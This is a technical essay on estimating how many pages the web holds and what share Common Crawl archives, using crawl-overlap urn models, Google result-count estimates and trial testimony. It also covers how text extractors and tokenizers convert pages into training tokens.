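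The agreement with Koehler supports the survival rate, but the coverage estimate has no comparable check. Paris, Paris and Baumann simulated the urn and the results matched their formula, which confirms the algebra but not the assumption that the crawler draws pages at random.

A good fit can't settle that question either. Suppose a crawler is always 1.5 times as likely as a random draw to fetch a page it has fetched before. Every overlap is then 1.5 times as large, so the line moves up but keeps its slope. The fit is as good as before, but the estimated coverage is 50% too high. Paris, Paris and Baumann allow for this kind of bias and look for it in how far each pair of crawls lies from the line. But a bias that affects all pairs equally doesn't add to that distance, because it becomes part of c.

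The German crawls probably favor the same pages, because they start from the same domains every time and reach well-linked pages first. This would make the true coverage lower than 46%. Paris, Paris and Baumann caution that the figure is weighted by the crawler's configuration and does not measure uniform coverage of every page the crawler could reach.

Fitting a separate line for each starting crawl gives estimates of coverage that rise over the years. Either the crawler became more efficient or the number of crawlable pages fell, but we can't tell which from the overlaps alone.

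### The discovery curve

Pairwise overlaps are one way to estimate α and c. In July 2026, Paris and colleagues used the same urn model to derive another, based on the discovery curve, which is the number of distinct URLs in a run of consecutive crawls.

The derivation follows the share of living URLs that the crawler has already fetched at least once. Call this share ρ. Each round changes it twice:

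1. The crawler draws a share c of all living URLs. This includes a share c of those it had not seen, so the seen share rises to ρ + c(1 − ρ).
2. A share 1 − α of the URLs disappears, and unseen ones replace them. The seen share falls to α[ρ + c(1 − ρ)].

After enough rounds, the gain and the loss balance, and ρ stops changing:

ρ = α[ρ + c(1 − ρ)], so ρ = αc / (1 − α(1 − c)).

The next random draw contains seen and unseen URLs in the same proportions as the urn. The long-run share of new pages in each crawl is therefore 1 − ρ, or

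new share = (1 − α) / (1 − α(1 − c)).

The quantity α(1 − c), which can be called q, is the probability that a URL survives a round without the crawler fetching it. The number of distinct URLs after T crawls is then

distinct URLs = M × [T × new share + αc(1 − q^T) / (1 − q)²].

The second term in the brackets accounts for the early crawls, when most pages are still new. It levels off, while the first term grows by the same amount with every crawl. The union of the snapshots therefore grows without limit even if the live web never gets larger. The crawler would run out of new URLs only if no page ever disappeared (α = 1).

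For example, suppose the web always has 1,000 live pages, 90% of which survive from one month to the next, and a crawler fetches 200 a month. The first crawl finds 200 new URLs, the second 164 and the third 138, and the number eventually levels off at about 71. After ten years the archive holds about 9,000 unique URLs, nine times the number live at any one time, and only about 700 of them are still live.

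Common Crawl's 95–100 billion unique URLs likewise include both live and dead pages, so the rise in this total does not show how large the live web is or whether it is growing.

### A worked example

Common Crawl publishes the new share, so one can put it into the formula to estimate the size of the crawlable set. The calculation below is an illustration, not a published result.

Assume that each monthly crawl has M = 2.1 billion pages and that 30% of them are new, as in the February 2026 snapshot that Foppiano announced. Rearranging the formula for the new share, here written ν, gives

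c = (1 − α)(1 − ν) / (αν), and N = M/c.

With a monthly survival rate of 0.95, c = 0.05 × 0.7 / (0.95 × 0.3) = 0.123, and N = 2.1 billion / 0.123 = 17 billion pages. Other survival rates give very different answers:

| Monthly survival | Yearly survival | Coverage per crawl | Crawlable pages | URLs that reappear in the next crawl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 28% | 26% | 8 billion | 23% |
| 0.95 | 54% | 12% | 17 billion | 12% |
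| 0.974 | 73% | 6.2% | 34 billion | 6.1% |
| 0.99 | 89% | 2.4% | 89 billion | 2.3% |

The third row uses the survival rate of the German university sites. All four rows fit the same published figures, so the new share alone can't show whether the crawlable set has 8 billion pages or 89 billion.

The answer varies this much because the new URLs in a crawl include both pages that have just appeared and a backlog of older pages the crawler hadn't reached. If few pages appear each month, most of the 630 million new URLs a month must come from the backlog, which then has to be very large. With faster turnover, recent pages supply most of them and the backlog can be small. Raising survival from 0.974 to 0.99 cuts monthly turnover from 2.6% to 1% and increases N by about the same factor.

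Based on the last column, one way to choose between the rows is to count the URLs that two neighbouring crawls share. In 2022 only 3.4% of July's URLs reappeared in August, which suggests the larger estimates in the lower half of the table. But the crawler tends to skip unchanged pages, which reduces the overlap and makes those estimates look more plausible than they should.

Another way is to request a random sample of archived URLs and compare the share still live with the share expected in each row. In all four rows of the model, a random draw from living pages turns up 70% known URLs, so the crawler has already seen 70% of living pages. With 34 billion crawlable pages, about 24 billion of the archive's 95–100 billion URLs would still be live, or a quarter. With 8 billion, about 6% would be live, and with 89 billion, nearly two thirds.

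### The new share also depends on scheduling

The share of new pages depends on the crawler's schedule as well as on the web, so a better survival rate would not fix the estimate. In early 2023 an average crawl had about 3 billion pages, and Nagel's figure of 60% revisits implies that about 40% were new. With the German survival rate, these figures give a crawlable set of 75 billion pages, close to the two-sample estimate of 77 billion, but the same calculation with the 2026 figures gives 34 billion.

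The number of crawlable pages is unlikely to have more than halved in three years. A simpler explanation is that Common Crawl now fetches fewer pages and uses more of its capacity for revisits. The formula gives the same estimate whether Common Crawl chooses to revisit more pages or runs short of new ones.

The results also change a lot from month to month. At the German survival rate, the formula gives 23 billion crawlable pages for June 2026, when 23% of pages were new, and 50 billion for October, when 38% were new. The formula is meant for a long-run average, not single months, but the difference shows how sensitive the estimate is to the share of new pages.

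### A permanent core and a changing remainder

The same urn model describes both overlaps and discovery curves, so if it is right, fitting it to either should give the same α and c. When Paris and colleagues fitted it to both using Common Crawl's domains from 2020 to 2025, the overlaps gave a higher survival rate than the discovery curve did, and no single pair of values could describe both.

Their solution is to split the population. A share κ forms a permanent core, which never disappears and which the crawler fetches every time. The remainder has its own survival rate, αᵣ, and its own coverage, cᵣ. The formula for the overlap becomes

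containment = κ + (1 − κ) × cᵣ × αᵣ^t.

As the time between crawls grows, the overlap no longer falls towards zero. It levels off at κ.

With this change, both fits gave a core of about 0.4. The agreement is encouraging, but it doesn't quite amount to two independent confirmations. Paris and colleagues note that the discovery curve determines κ only loosely, because a larger core with a different remainder can produce almost the same curve. The two fits also still gave different values of cᵣ, which suggests that the remainder is itself a mixture of domains that recur often and domains that hardly ever do. Paris and colleagues propose replacing the two groups with a gradual scale based on each domain's harmonic centrality rank, but leave this to later work.

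The formula probably overstates the core slightly. Containment is a share of the pages or domains in a crawl, so it should level off at the core's share of a crawl, not its share of the whole population. The core's share of a crawl is larger, because the crawler fetches all of the core and only part of the remainder:

core's share of a crawl = κ / (κ + (1 − κ)cᵣ).

Paris and colleagues give a coverage of about 0.78 for Common Crawl's domains. If the remainder has the same coverage, an overlap that levels off at 0.4 implies that the core is about 34% of the population.

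They also applied the split model to the German university crawls from 2013 to 2019, counting URLs. The core was only 0.06, and the remainder had a survival rate of 0.62 and a coverage of 0.51. If that survival rate is yearly, the split model and the earlier single-population model predict almost the same overlap for crawls four years apart, about 13%. But when extrapolated to crawls zero years apart, the split model gives a total coverage of roughly 54%, compared with 46% for the single-population model. Adding a core of just a few percent therefore lowers the estimated number of crawlable pages by more than a tenth.

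### Domains are not URLs

The core of 0.4 is a share of domains and can't be applied to pages, because a domain counts as present if the crawler fetched any page from it, even if it fetched completely different pages the month before.

Of the 37.2 million domains in the July 2022 snapshot, 31.5 million (85%) were also in August's, but only 3.4% of its URLs were. *ClueWeb22* attributes this to sparse sampling, with the crawler visiting much the same part of the web in both months but taking different pages from it.

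The same comparison limits the size of any permanent core of URLs, meaning those the crawler successfully fetches every time. These URLs must be in both snapshots, so in 2022 there were at most 104.3 million of them, well under 1% of a crawlable set of tens of billions of pages. A core this small can still distort an estimate, as the home page example showed, because it can make up much of the overlap between two crawls.

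Paris and colleagues fitted the overlap model to domains because Common Crawl sets its page limits and rankings at that level. A fit to Common Crawl's URLs would be more useful for estimating the amount of text, but they did not do one. Common Crawl presented a contribution on crawl theory at a digital libraries conference in Faro in autumn 2026, but its blog lists no URL-level follow-up.

Most of the data for such a fit is already public. Common Crawl's counts of unique URLs over its latest crawls give the discovery curve precisely enough, but the overlaps it charts may not be precise enough. July and August 2022 together had about 5.6 billion unique URLs, so the 1% error of a HyperLogLog estimate is 56 million, more than half of the 104 million URLs they shared. A reliable fit would need exact counts from the index for many pairs of crawls, like the count in ClueWeb22.

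### The crawler's rules define the crawlable set

Even a perfect fit would estimate only the pages that Common Crawl could have fetched under its own rules, which change over time. ClueWeb22 gives a limit of 25 million URLs for a top domain as of 2021, while Nagel's slides give 35 million for 2022. A higher limit lets Common Crawl fetch more pages, so the estimate could grow even if no one had written a new page.

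Website owners also affect the estimated total. ClueWeb22 found that the number of pages from Google, Twitter and Pinterest in Common Crawl dropped noticeably after failed fetches were removed. Many sites restrict how often a crawler can make requests, and they have more reason to make exceptions for a search engine, which sends them visitors. Pages the crawler never fetches can't add to the overlap between snapshots, so the estimates leave them out.

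The survival rate has the same limitation. The model counts a page as dead if its site blocks the crawler or a ranking change removes it from the list, even if people can still read it. When a page is missing from several crawls and then returns, the model can't distinguish a page the crawler missed from one that went offline for a while. Paris and colleagues therefore describe α as the survival rate within the urn, which may differ from the survival rate on the web.

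Domain counts show how much the method can miss. Applied to the domains in the July and August 2022 snapshots, the two-sample formula estimates a total of 46 million. But the ten billion pages in ClueWeb22 came from 66 million domains, and 38.6 million of these were not in the July snapshot. ClueWeb22 and the July snapshot together had about 76 million domains, so the formula missed at least 30 million that a search engine had already found.

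## What share of the indexed web Common Crawl holds

Researchers can use the overlap between snapshots to estimate only the number of pages that Common Crawl's rules allow it to fetch. To estimate how many pages those rules exclude, they need a page count from a collector with different rules. Villalobos and colleagues use Google's index as a stand-in for the whole indexed web because Google is the most widely used search engine. They expect the sizes of the two to agree to within a factor of two to five.

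Some evidence suggests that other search engines add little. Van den Bosch, Bogers and de Kunder (2016), in *Estimating search engine index size variability*, report a 2006 comparison in which Google and Microsoft's Live Search each lacked less than 10% of the other's URLs. But the comparison used pages from search results, so it probably overstates the overlap between the two engines for obscure pages.

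### Estimating an index from word counts

Google does not publish an exact page count, but it does report roughly how many results it has for a search. Van den Bosch and colleagues worked out how to turn those numbers into an index size. If a word appears on 1% of web pages, and Google reports a billion pages containing it, the index should have about 100 billion pages. In general,

N = R / f,

where R is the number of results Google reports for a word and f is the share of pages containing that word in a reference collection.

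Villalobos and colleagues applied the method in four steps:

1. They measured word frequencies in RefinedWeb, a large collection of cleaned-up web pages.
2. They picked 100 "pivot words" at equal steps on a logarithmic scale of frequency, so that the list ran evenly from very common words to rare ones. (A random choice would yield mostly rare words, since half the distinct words in a collection may occur only once.)
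3. They looked up the number of results for each word through Google's Custom Search JSON API, a service that lets programs run searches.
4. They calculated an index size from each word and examined the spread of the 100 answers.

For example, one of the words van den Bosch and colleagues used was "basketball". It appeared on 5,183 (0.975%) of the 531,624 pages in their reference collection, which came from DMOZ, a web directory with human editors. If Google reports 2.4 billion results for the word, its index would have about 2.4 billion / 0.00975 = 246 billion pages.

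The word "illini", the name of a university's sports teams, was on only 86 pages. If Google reports 50 million results for it, the estimate is 309 billion. With so few pages, chance can change the estimate substantially. If the word had been on 70 pages, the same number of results would have given an estimate of 380 billion.

Villalobos and colleagues used 100 words to estimate the number of pages in the indexed web. Their median estimate was 250 billion and their mean was 330 billion, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1,200 billion.

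That interval describes how much the estimates from single words vary, not how uncertain their average is. If the words' errors were independent, averaging 100 estimates would narrow the range to roughly 220–280 billion. But some errors affect every word. If Google's counts are all double the true values, averaging over a thousand more words won't correct the error. The wide interval is therefore a more sensible guide, although it doesn't measure these shared errors either.

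### From the page count to a share

For the other side of the comparison, Villalobos and colleagues put Common Crawl at 75 billion unique URLs (not captures, of which it had over three times as many). The share is

75 billion / 250 billion = 30%.

At the ends of the interval, it is 75 / 1,200 = 6% and 75 / 100 = 75%.

Villalobos and colleagues describe Google's index as "about 4 times more" than Common Crawl, which fits the mean estimate (330 / 75 = 4.4). The 30% share instead fits the median estimate, which is 3.3 times as large as Common Crawl. The mean is higher because a few words give very high estimates.

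The median is the better choice for calculating a share because the order of the calculation doesn't change the result. Dividing 75 billion by the median index size of 250 billion gives 30%, and so does taking the median of the shares implied by the individual estimates. Dividing by the mean index size instead gives 23%, but if the estimates follow the log-normal curve that Villalobos and colleagues describe, calculating a share from each word's estimate and then averaging the shares gives about 40%.

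Because the 30% is a by-product of the page count, the estimated total amount of text depends on how good the 250 billion is.

### How good are Google's result counts?

Van den Bosch and colleagues tested the method on four collections whose size they knew:

| Collection | Average words per document | Error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times articles | 837 | +126% |
| Held-out DMOZ pages | 477 | −1.3% |
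| English Wikipedia | 447 | +3.6% |
| Reuters news stories | 295 | −7.0% |

The method did well on three of the four and was off by more than a factor of two on the other, probably because of article length. Longer articles contain more different words, so each pivot word appears in a larger share of them than of the documents in the reference collection. Similarly, if the pages in Google's index contain more text than the cleaned pages in RefinedWeb, because menus and footers count too, the estimate of 250 billion is too high.

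Changes in vocabulary matter much less. When Villalobos and colleagues measured word frequencies in web pages from different years between 2013 and 2021, their estimates changed by less than 10%.

A bigger problem is that Google doesn't count the results. For every word, a search engine keeps a list of the pages that contain it, with the most promising pages first. Pandu Nayak, a senior Google search engineer, testified in the US government's antitrust case against Google that the search engine stops reading these lists when it has tens of thousands of candidates, because reading to the end would take too long (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Transcript of Bench Trial*, 2023). As van den Bosch and colleagues point out, an engine that stops early has to estimate the total from the part it has read. Google also spreads its index over many servers, some of which may be slow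 or out of date when a query arrives.

Villalobos and colleagues used Google's programming interface, which gave about twice as many results as its ordinary web page did for the same words. They don't establish which count is more accurate. Based on the web page's counts, the index would have about 125 billion pages, and Common Crawl's share would be 60%.

Villalobos and colleagues say this difference is the main reason their figure is so much higher than earlier ones, but it explains only part of the gap. The highest estimate van den Bosch and colleagues obtained was 49.4 billion pages, in December 2011, and 125 billion is two and a half times that. The rest must come from the choice of words and reference collection, from growth of the index, or from changes in how Google reports results.

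### An index that doesn't seem to grow

Van den Bosch and colleagues repeated their measurement every day from March 2006 to January 2015. They did not find the steady growth they expected. The estimates for Google fluctuated between the peak of 49.4 billion and a low of 1.96 billion on 24 November 2014. Six weeks later, the estimate was back at 45.7 billion.

They attribute most or all of this to real changes in the index, because the estimates from different words rose and fell together and 20 of 24 changes Google announced to its systems coincided with a jump or a step. But a change in how Google calculates its result counts would also move all the estimates together. Google is unlikely to have removed 95% of its pages in late 2014 and restored them by early January, so at least the largest swings probably come from changes in how it calculates the counts.

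The tracking website *The size of the World Wide Web (The Internet)* (de Kunder, 2025) has continued the series using 50 words. Its last estimate, on 15 January 2025, was at least 3.98 billion pages for Google and Bing combined. That is about a sixtieth of the 250 billion that Villalobos and colleagues published the year before using essentially the same method.

Averaged over the swings, the index looks roughly flat over a decade, which Villalobos and colleagues find surprising because the number of internet users and the number of Wikipedia pages both grow by about 2–3% a year. They offer three explanations:

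- Pages may disappear about as fast as new ones appear. Most studies find that between 2% and 16% of links break each year.
- Google may keep its index within a fixed range to save money, dropping the least useful pages as better ones arrive.
- Google and Common Crawl may both miss the parts of the world where the internet is growing fastest.

Nayak's testimony somewhat supports the second. Asked whether Google had expanded its index in the previous three years, Nayak didn't know of any specific change, and argued that Google can improve an index by replacing junk with better pages, without enlarging it. If Google does this, the size of the index reflects Google's budget as well as the size of the web, and a flat index isn't evidence that people have stopped adding text.

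It will soon be impossible to repeat the measurement in the same way. De Kunder's series stopped because Google had made automated retrieval of its results too difficult. Google's *Custom Search JSON API* documentation says that the API is closed to new customers and will shut down on 1 January 2027. *Evolving Programmable Search Engine* says that Google is also withdrawing whole-web search from its free search tool. Researchers who need full web search can apply for a replacement, but its result counts may not be comparable.

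### The 400 billion documents from the antitrust trial

Another figure for the size of Google's index comes from the same trial. On 18 October 2023, Kenneth Dintzer, a lawyer for the Justice Department, asked Nayak whether the index had held about 400 billion documents in 2020. Nayak replied, "I don't know the specific number, but maybe." Dintzer presumably took the figure from evidence in the case, which would make it better than a guess. Nayak also agreed that the number of documents had fallen for a period, but did not say when or by how much.

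The U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), a trial exhibit summarising the call, uses "document" to mean either a web page or the version of it that Google constructs and keeps in its database. Search engines usually try to keep one version of a page that exists at several URLs, while Common Crawl's figure of 75 billion counts each URL separately. So 400 billion documents could correspond to more than 400 billion URLs.

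Google says only that its index covers "hundreds of billions of webpages" and takes up well over 100 million gigabytes. Taken literally, that means at least 200 billion pages and fewer than a trillion, which excludes both ends of Villalobos and colleagues' interval. It also means that de Kunder's last reading was too low by a factor of at least 50. The storage figure doesn't narrow the range, because 100 million gigabytes would be 400 kilobytes per page for 250 billion pages and 250 kilobytes for 400 billion, and either is plausible for an index that holds more than the text.

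The table shows the share each figure implies, first with the 75 billion URLs that Villalobos and colleagues used and then with the 95–100 billion that Common Crawl has probably collected by now. It also includes their calculation for the case where 20% of web pages are in English instead of 45%, which would make the index 2.25 times as large.

| Basis for the size of Google's index | Pages (billions) | Share at 75 billion URLs | Share at 95–100 billion URLs |
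|---|---|---|---|
| Low end of the interval | 100 | 75% | 95–100% |
| Median, halved to match Google's web page | 125 | 60% | 76–80% |
| Median | 250 | 30% | 38–40% |
| Mean | 330 | 23% | 29–30% |
| Figure put to Nayak at the trial | 400 | 19% | 24–25% |
| Median, if 20% of pages are in English | 560 | 13% | 17–18% |
| High end of the interval | 1,200 | 6% | 8% |

An index of 250–400 billion pages fits the word counts, the trial and Google's description, and would put the share for 2024 at 19–30%. But none of these sources is precise, and the 400 billion figure is for 2020. The last column also combines a 2026 count of URLs with older estimates of the index, and the share rises with every new crawl unless the index grows too.

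### Why the quotient is not a true share

Common Crawl's archive includes deleted pages and live pages that Google has decided not to index. It could therefore be larger than the indexed web, although Villalobos and colleagues treat it as a subset.

The 30% is the number of URLs in the archive divided by the number in Google's index. The share of Google's index that the archive holds would be the number of URLs in both, divided by the number in the index. The two figures are equal only if every archived URL is also in the index.

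The ratio of URLs in Common Crawl's archive to pages in Google's index becomes a worse estimate of the share of the index that Common Crawl holds as the archive ages. Common Crawl now adds about 8 billion new URLs a year. If Google's index stayed at 250 billion pages, the ratio would pass 100% in about 19 years, even if most of the archived pages had vanished from the web by then and Common Crawl had never fetched most of the index.

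The urn model from the overlap estimates gives a rough idea of the difference today. If Common Crawl's URLs survive at the same rate as German university pages, about 24 billion of them are still live. If Google had indexed all of those, the true share would be 24 billion / 250 billion, or about 10%. The other survival rates give shares of 2% to 25%.

However, Google hasn't indexed all of them. IndexCheckr, a company that sells tools for checking whether pages are in Google's index, tests a sample of pages every month. It takes the pages from sitemaps, which list pages that site owners want people to find. In May 2026, Google had indexed 59.8% of the 250,000 URLs in the sample, which came from 20,000 domains (IndexCheckr's *Google Indexometer* (2026)). If the same were true of Common Crawl's live pages, the true share would be about 6% rather than 10%. The indexed percentage could well be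 lower for average web pages, because the sample comes only from the million most popular sites.

The share matters less for estimating the total stock of text than for estimating how much text a model developer could still add, because the number of archived URLs cancels out of the total when the share is calculated from an estimate of the index's size. Under the same assumptions, Common Crawl holds more than 70 billion pages that are no longer online, and their text is additional to the text in Google's index. If the true share is 10% rather than 30%, the archive is missing 90% of the indexed pages rather than 70%.

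A direct measurement would take a random sample of pages from the index and check how many are in Common Crawl. Krishna Bharat and Andrei Broder compared search engines this way in 1997. According to van den Bosch and colleagues, they sent 35,000 random queries to four engines, picked a random page from the first 100 results for each, and searched the other engines for that page's most distinctive words to see if they had it too. Checking for a page is much easier with Common Crawl, since anyone can look up a URL in its public index. Getting a random sample is still a problem, because the top 100 results favour prominent pages and so does Common Crawl. A share measured this way would probably be too high.

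ClueWeb22, a set of ten billion pages from a search engine, allows a version of this test for a single snapshot. Common Crawl's July 2022 snapshot contained 4.4% of those pages, although its 3.1 billion pages equal only 1.2% of an index of 250 billion. All snapshots combined must contain at least 4.4% of the ClueWeb22 pages, and probably much more.

### Does the web have a percentage at all?

Many of the people who know Common Crawl best dislike this question. As Henry Thompson told Behrendt, the web has no total number of pages because servers generate pages on request. *Index size and estimation*, a chapter section in a Stanford textbook, gives the example of Yahoo's server, which answered a request for any made-up address on its site with a valid page containing a message that the requested page did not exist, so each of the infinitely many possible addresses had a page.

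Thompson did accept that web servers successfully send a finite total amount of text to all recipients during the weeks of a particular crawl, but saw no practical way to measure that total.

Baack (2024) interviewed Common Crawl's director and its main crawl engineer for *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*. Both said the archive holds only part of the web, but neither gave a percentage. The engineer called the idea that Common Crawl contains the entire web "absolutely not true" and judged its share of existing URLs to be "very, very small". The director called the web "practically infinite" and described the archive as an academic sampling of it.

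A search index is finite, so a share of it is meaningful even if outsiders don't know its exact size. Descriptions of Common Crawl's share as "very, very small" and as 30% can both be right, because they use different denominators. In 2016 Google said it knew of 130 trillion pages, up from 30 trillion in 2013, but had not indexed them all (Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Knows Of 130 Trillion Pages On The Web* (2016)). Common Crawl's 75 billion URLs are 0.06% of 130 trillion.

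This reply works, but it makes the percentage depend on which pages Google chooses to index. If Google removed 100 billion junk pages from an index of 250 billion, the percentage would rise from 30% to 50% even if Common Crawl fetched nothing new.

Greg Lindahl, now Common Crawl's chief technology officer, asked in Behrendt's thread whether it matters if the crawl lacks an unpopular YouTube video or the page for an out-of-stock Amazon product. He had once tried to measure how well the crawler for the search engine blekko chose its pages, but never found a way. Nagel added that Common Crawl had only a few hundred thousand pages from YouTube, a tiny fraction of the site, and that these hold little text because the crawler doesn't save the videos. A page count gives such a page the same weight as a long article, so YouTube's missing pages could make Common Crawl's coverage of web text look much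 worse than it is.

### Coverage site by site

A total for the web may be impossible to calculate, but sitemaps allow a true share to be calculated for some websites, because the site's list of pages can be compared with Common Crawl's. If a site's sitemap has 10,000 URLs and Common Crawl has 6,000 URLs from that site, of which 3,500 are in the sitemap, the true share is 35%. Dividing 6,000 by 10,000 would give 60%, by counting deleted pages and duplicate addresses as coverage.

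Stolz and Hepp (2015), in *Towards Crawling the Web for Structured Data*, checked whether Common Crawl was complete enough for research on online shops by comparing the shops' sitemaps with their URLs in the archive. They suspected that the crawler would miss product pages, which tend to be many clicks from the home page.

The comparison should use many snapshots rather than one. As a shortcut, Common Crawl suggests in its post on measuring coverage using the number of a site's pages that the crawler's database lists as fetched and still fresh. A new version of its host index, now in public testing, includes this number. Common Crawl also recommends using sitemaps to calculate the fraction of a site that the crawler has fetched, but only for some websites, because others have no sitemap or an inaccurate one.

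In early 2022, Nagel wrote in Behrendt's thread that the crawler visited more than 30 million domains and got URLs from the sitemaps of about 12 million. At least half of the domains therefore had no usable sitemap. They are unlikely to resemble the rest, because a site with a well-kept sitemap probably also has working links and an owner who wants visitors.

Common Crawl takes some of its addresses from sitemaps, so a page listed in one is more likely to be archived than a page the crawler has to find through links. Coverage of listed pages is therefore probably higher than coverage of pages in general.

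Average coverage per site can be much higher than the share of all pages that Common Crawl holds. If Common Crawl has 90 of one site's 100 pages and 100,000 of another's 10 million, its average coverage of the two sites is about 45%, but it has only 1% of their combined pages. This pattern is likely because limits on pages per domain and host barely affect small sites but restrict the largest ones. An estimate of the total text needs the share of all pages, which depends almost entirely on a few huge sites.

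Sitemaps would be most useful combined with a check of Google's index. A researcher could draw a sample of URLs listed in sitemaps, as IndexCheckr does, keep those that Google has indexed, and look them up in Common Crawl. If 600 of 1,000 URLs were in Google's index and 120 of those were also in the archive, Common Crawl would hold 20% of the indexed pages in the sample. This method would still cover only sites with sitemaps, but it would not require an estimate of the size of Google's index, and deleted pages could not inflate the result.

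## How much text an average page yields

The formula converts a number of pages into an amount of text using B, the average number of bytes of plain text on a page, and T, the number of tokens per byte. Villalobos and colleagues measured B on pages from Common Crawl and found that it rose from about 6,100 bytes in 2013 to 8,200 in 2021, or nearly 4% a year. They used 7,000 bytes in their estimate, with the 2013 and 2021 figures as the ends of a 95% interval.

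They then assumed 4 bytes per token, with an interval of 2 to 5, which gives

7,000 / 4 = 1,750 tokens per page.

At the extremes of both intervals, an average page could yield as few as 1,220 tokens (6,100 / 5) or as many as 4,100 (8,200 / 2). Most of that range comes from uncertainty in the number of bytes per token. The intervals also don't account for different definitions of "the text on a page", which can mean everything a visitor could read there, including menus and cookie notices, or only the main content.

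### One page from HTML to tokens

*DataComp-LM* (2024), which set up a benchmark for comparing training datasets, prints the same web page as three different programs extracted it. The page is a New York Times article from 1990 that lists ten antiques and flea markets, with addresses and telephone numbers. A page like this goes through four steps:

1. The crawler stores the HTML that the server sends. In June 2026 the average capture came to about 186,000 bytes before compression (354.59 TiB divided by 2.10 billion pages), and most of that is markup, scripts and other code.
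2. A parser strips out the markup. Common Crawl's WET files stop here. The WET version of the New York Times page opens with a warning about old browsers, the labels of a search box and a login link. After the article come about ninety lines of site menu, from "World" and "Politics" to "Terms of Sale".
3. An extractor tries to remove everything except the main text. One called Resiliparse kept the article, its date and a notice about how the newspaper digitised its archive. Another, Trafilatura, kept only the article and a stray "Continue reading" link.
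4. A tokenizer splits what remains into tokens. A common word like "market" is usually one token, while a telephone number takes several.

Extractors rely on fairly crude clues. jusText, a third popular extractor, cuts a page into blocks and scores each by its length, the share of its text inside links, and how often it uses common words such as "the" and "of". The menu entry "Real Estate" is short, consists entirely of a link and has no such words, so jusText drops it. But a table of prices scores much the same. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) found that jusText generally removes tables and often drops blocks of computer code. Trafilatura keeps more of both, though it can lose the contents of table cells and the line breaks in code.

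A shorter extract is therefore not always cleaner, and extractors also sometimes add text. *DataComp-LM* prints another page, a question about when to use a dash, for which Trafilatura's extract includes the question twice.

Newer extractors use a language model to decide which text to keep. Ma, Qiu and colleagues (*AICC*, 2025) first remove scripts, styling and page headers. They then split the rest wherever a browser would start a new line, and a small model labels each block "main" or "other". Running the model on every page would take too much computation, so they group pages built from the same template, run it on one page per group and turn its labels into rules for the others. By their count, Common Crawl's 300 billion HTML documents form about 1.2 billion such groups, so the model has to run on only 0.4% of the pages.

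On 7,887 pages with hand-checked answers, their extractor scored 0.82 out of 1 for overlap with the correct text, and Trafilatura scored 0.64. For code blocks, the scores were 0.91 and 0.13. Even the better extractor makes many mistakes, so any figure for the amount of main text on a web page is inexact and depends on the extractor used.

### The same pages through different extractors

*DataComp-LM* also ran the programs on about 900,000 pages from ten WARC files and measured the average length of their output:

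| Text | Characters per page | Tokens per page |
|---|---|---|
| WET | 6,580 | 2,824 |
| Resiliparse | 3,227 | 1,329 |
| Trafilatura | 2,901 | 1,179 |

More than half of the WET text is therefore material that both extractors discard. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) reports the same problem, and Hugging Face used the WARC files instead because the WET text kept too many menus. In both projects, language models trained on WET text also did worse on benchmarks, so the extra text is mostly a nuisance for training.

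A larger and more recent comparison, in *FLUX* (Gowtham, Rupesh et al., 2026), found a wider gap between the two extractors. Resiliparse extracted 279.4 billion tokens from 10,000 WARC files in the December 2025 snapshot, while Trafilatura extracted 136.7 billion, or 51% less. On English pages alone, Resiliparse extracted 54.6 billion and Trafilatura 35.5 billion, or 35% less.

If that snapshot had 100,000 WARC files, as the 2026 ones do, 10,000 files hold about 216 million pages. On that assumption, Resiliparse yielded 1,290 tokens per page and Trafilatura 630. The Resiliparse figure is close to the 1,329 in the table. It is also close to the 1,200 tokens per document in *DataComp-LM*'s full collection of Common Crawl data from before 2023, where Resiliparse extracted 240 trillion tokens from 200 billion documents.

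The Trafilatura figure, however, is about half of the 1,179 in the table. One likely reason is that *DataComp-LM* averaged only over pages for which an extractor returned something, while the 216 million also include pages on which Trafilatura found no main text. The settings may have differed too, since Resiliparse has an option to keep only the main content, which *DataComp-LM* used.

The totals in *FLUX* also need some caution. *FLUX* reports 279.5 billion tokens for its own parser in one table and 504.5 billion in another, both for 10,000 files from the same snapshot. The parser's two English totals are much closer, at 54.0 and 57.9 billion, so the 35% difference on English pages is probably more reliable.

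Ma and colleagues got 7.3 trillion tokens from two snapshots, or 1,200 to 1,800 tokens per page if each snapshot had two to three billion pages.

Filtering changes the comparison between extractors again. Li and colleagues ran three extractors on the same pages, then applied identical quality filters and duplicate removal to the results. Resiliparse yielded 193 billion tokens, Trafilatura 135 billion and jusText 124 billion. Of the pages that passed the filters, 61% passed with only one extractor. The filters evaluate the extracted text, so a page can fail with one extractor because of leftover menus and pass with another.

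Li and colleagues combined the text that passed the filters from all three extractors, after relaxing the filters slightly for two of them. This yielded up to 71% more tokens than Resiliparse alone, or up to 58% more after another round of deduplication. The models they trained on the combined text did about as well on benchmarks. A low yield from one extractor can therefore mean that it lost usable text, and an estimate of the stock based on a single extractor and a strict filter will be too low.

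The extra text from a lenient extractor doesn't always survive filtering, though. In an earlier test by Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2025), reported in *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)*, only 19% of Resiliparse's tokens passed the filters, compared with 43% of Trafilatura's and 50% of jusText's. At rates like these, Resiliparse would lose its whole lead over Trafilatura, whereas it kept a 43% lead in Li and colleagues' test.

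### Bytes per token

The number of bytes in a token depends on how common the text's patterns were in the tokenizer's training sample. The usual method starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. Frequent English words end up as single tokens, while a word in a language that was rare in the sample stays in several pieces, some only a byte or two long.

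Villalobos and colleagues measured the number of characters per token for several kinds of text. The table shows their results for the tokenizers of two OpenAI models, GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-4 (2023).

| Text | GPT-2 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Books | 4.15 | 4.31 |
| English web pages (RefinedWeb) | 4.2 | 4.41 |
| Computer code from GitHub | 2.53 | 3.78 |
| European Parliament proceedings | 2.5 | not measured |
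| Mathematics exercises | 2.22 | 2.25 |
| Modern Chinese poetry | not measured | 2.1 |

The usual 4 bytes per token thus applies to English prose. Code needs more tokens for the same number of characters because of its punctuation and indentation, although the GPT-4 tokenizer encodes it much more efficiently than the older one. Both tokenizers also use many tokens for numbers.

Villalobos and colleagues treat characters and bytes as equivalent here, which is nearly true for English. But a Chinese character normally takes three bytes, so 2.1 Chinese characters per token would be 6.3 bytes, well outside their interval of 2 to 5. Their figure for Chinese is therefore probably in bytes already.

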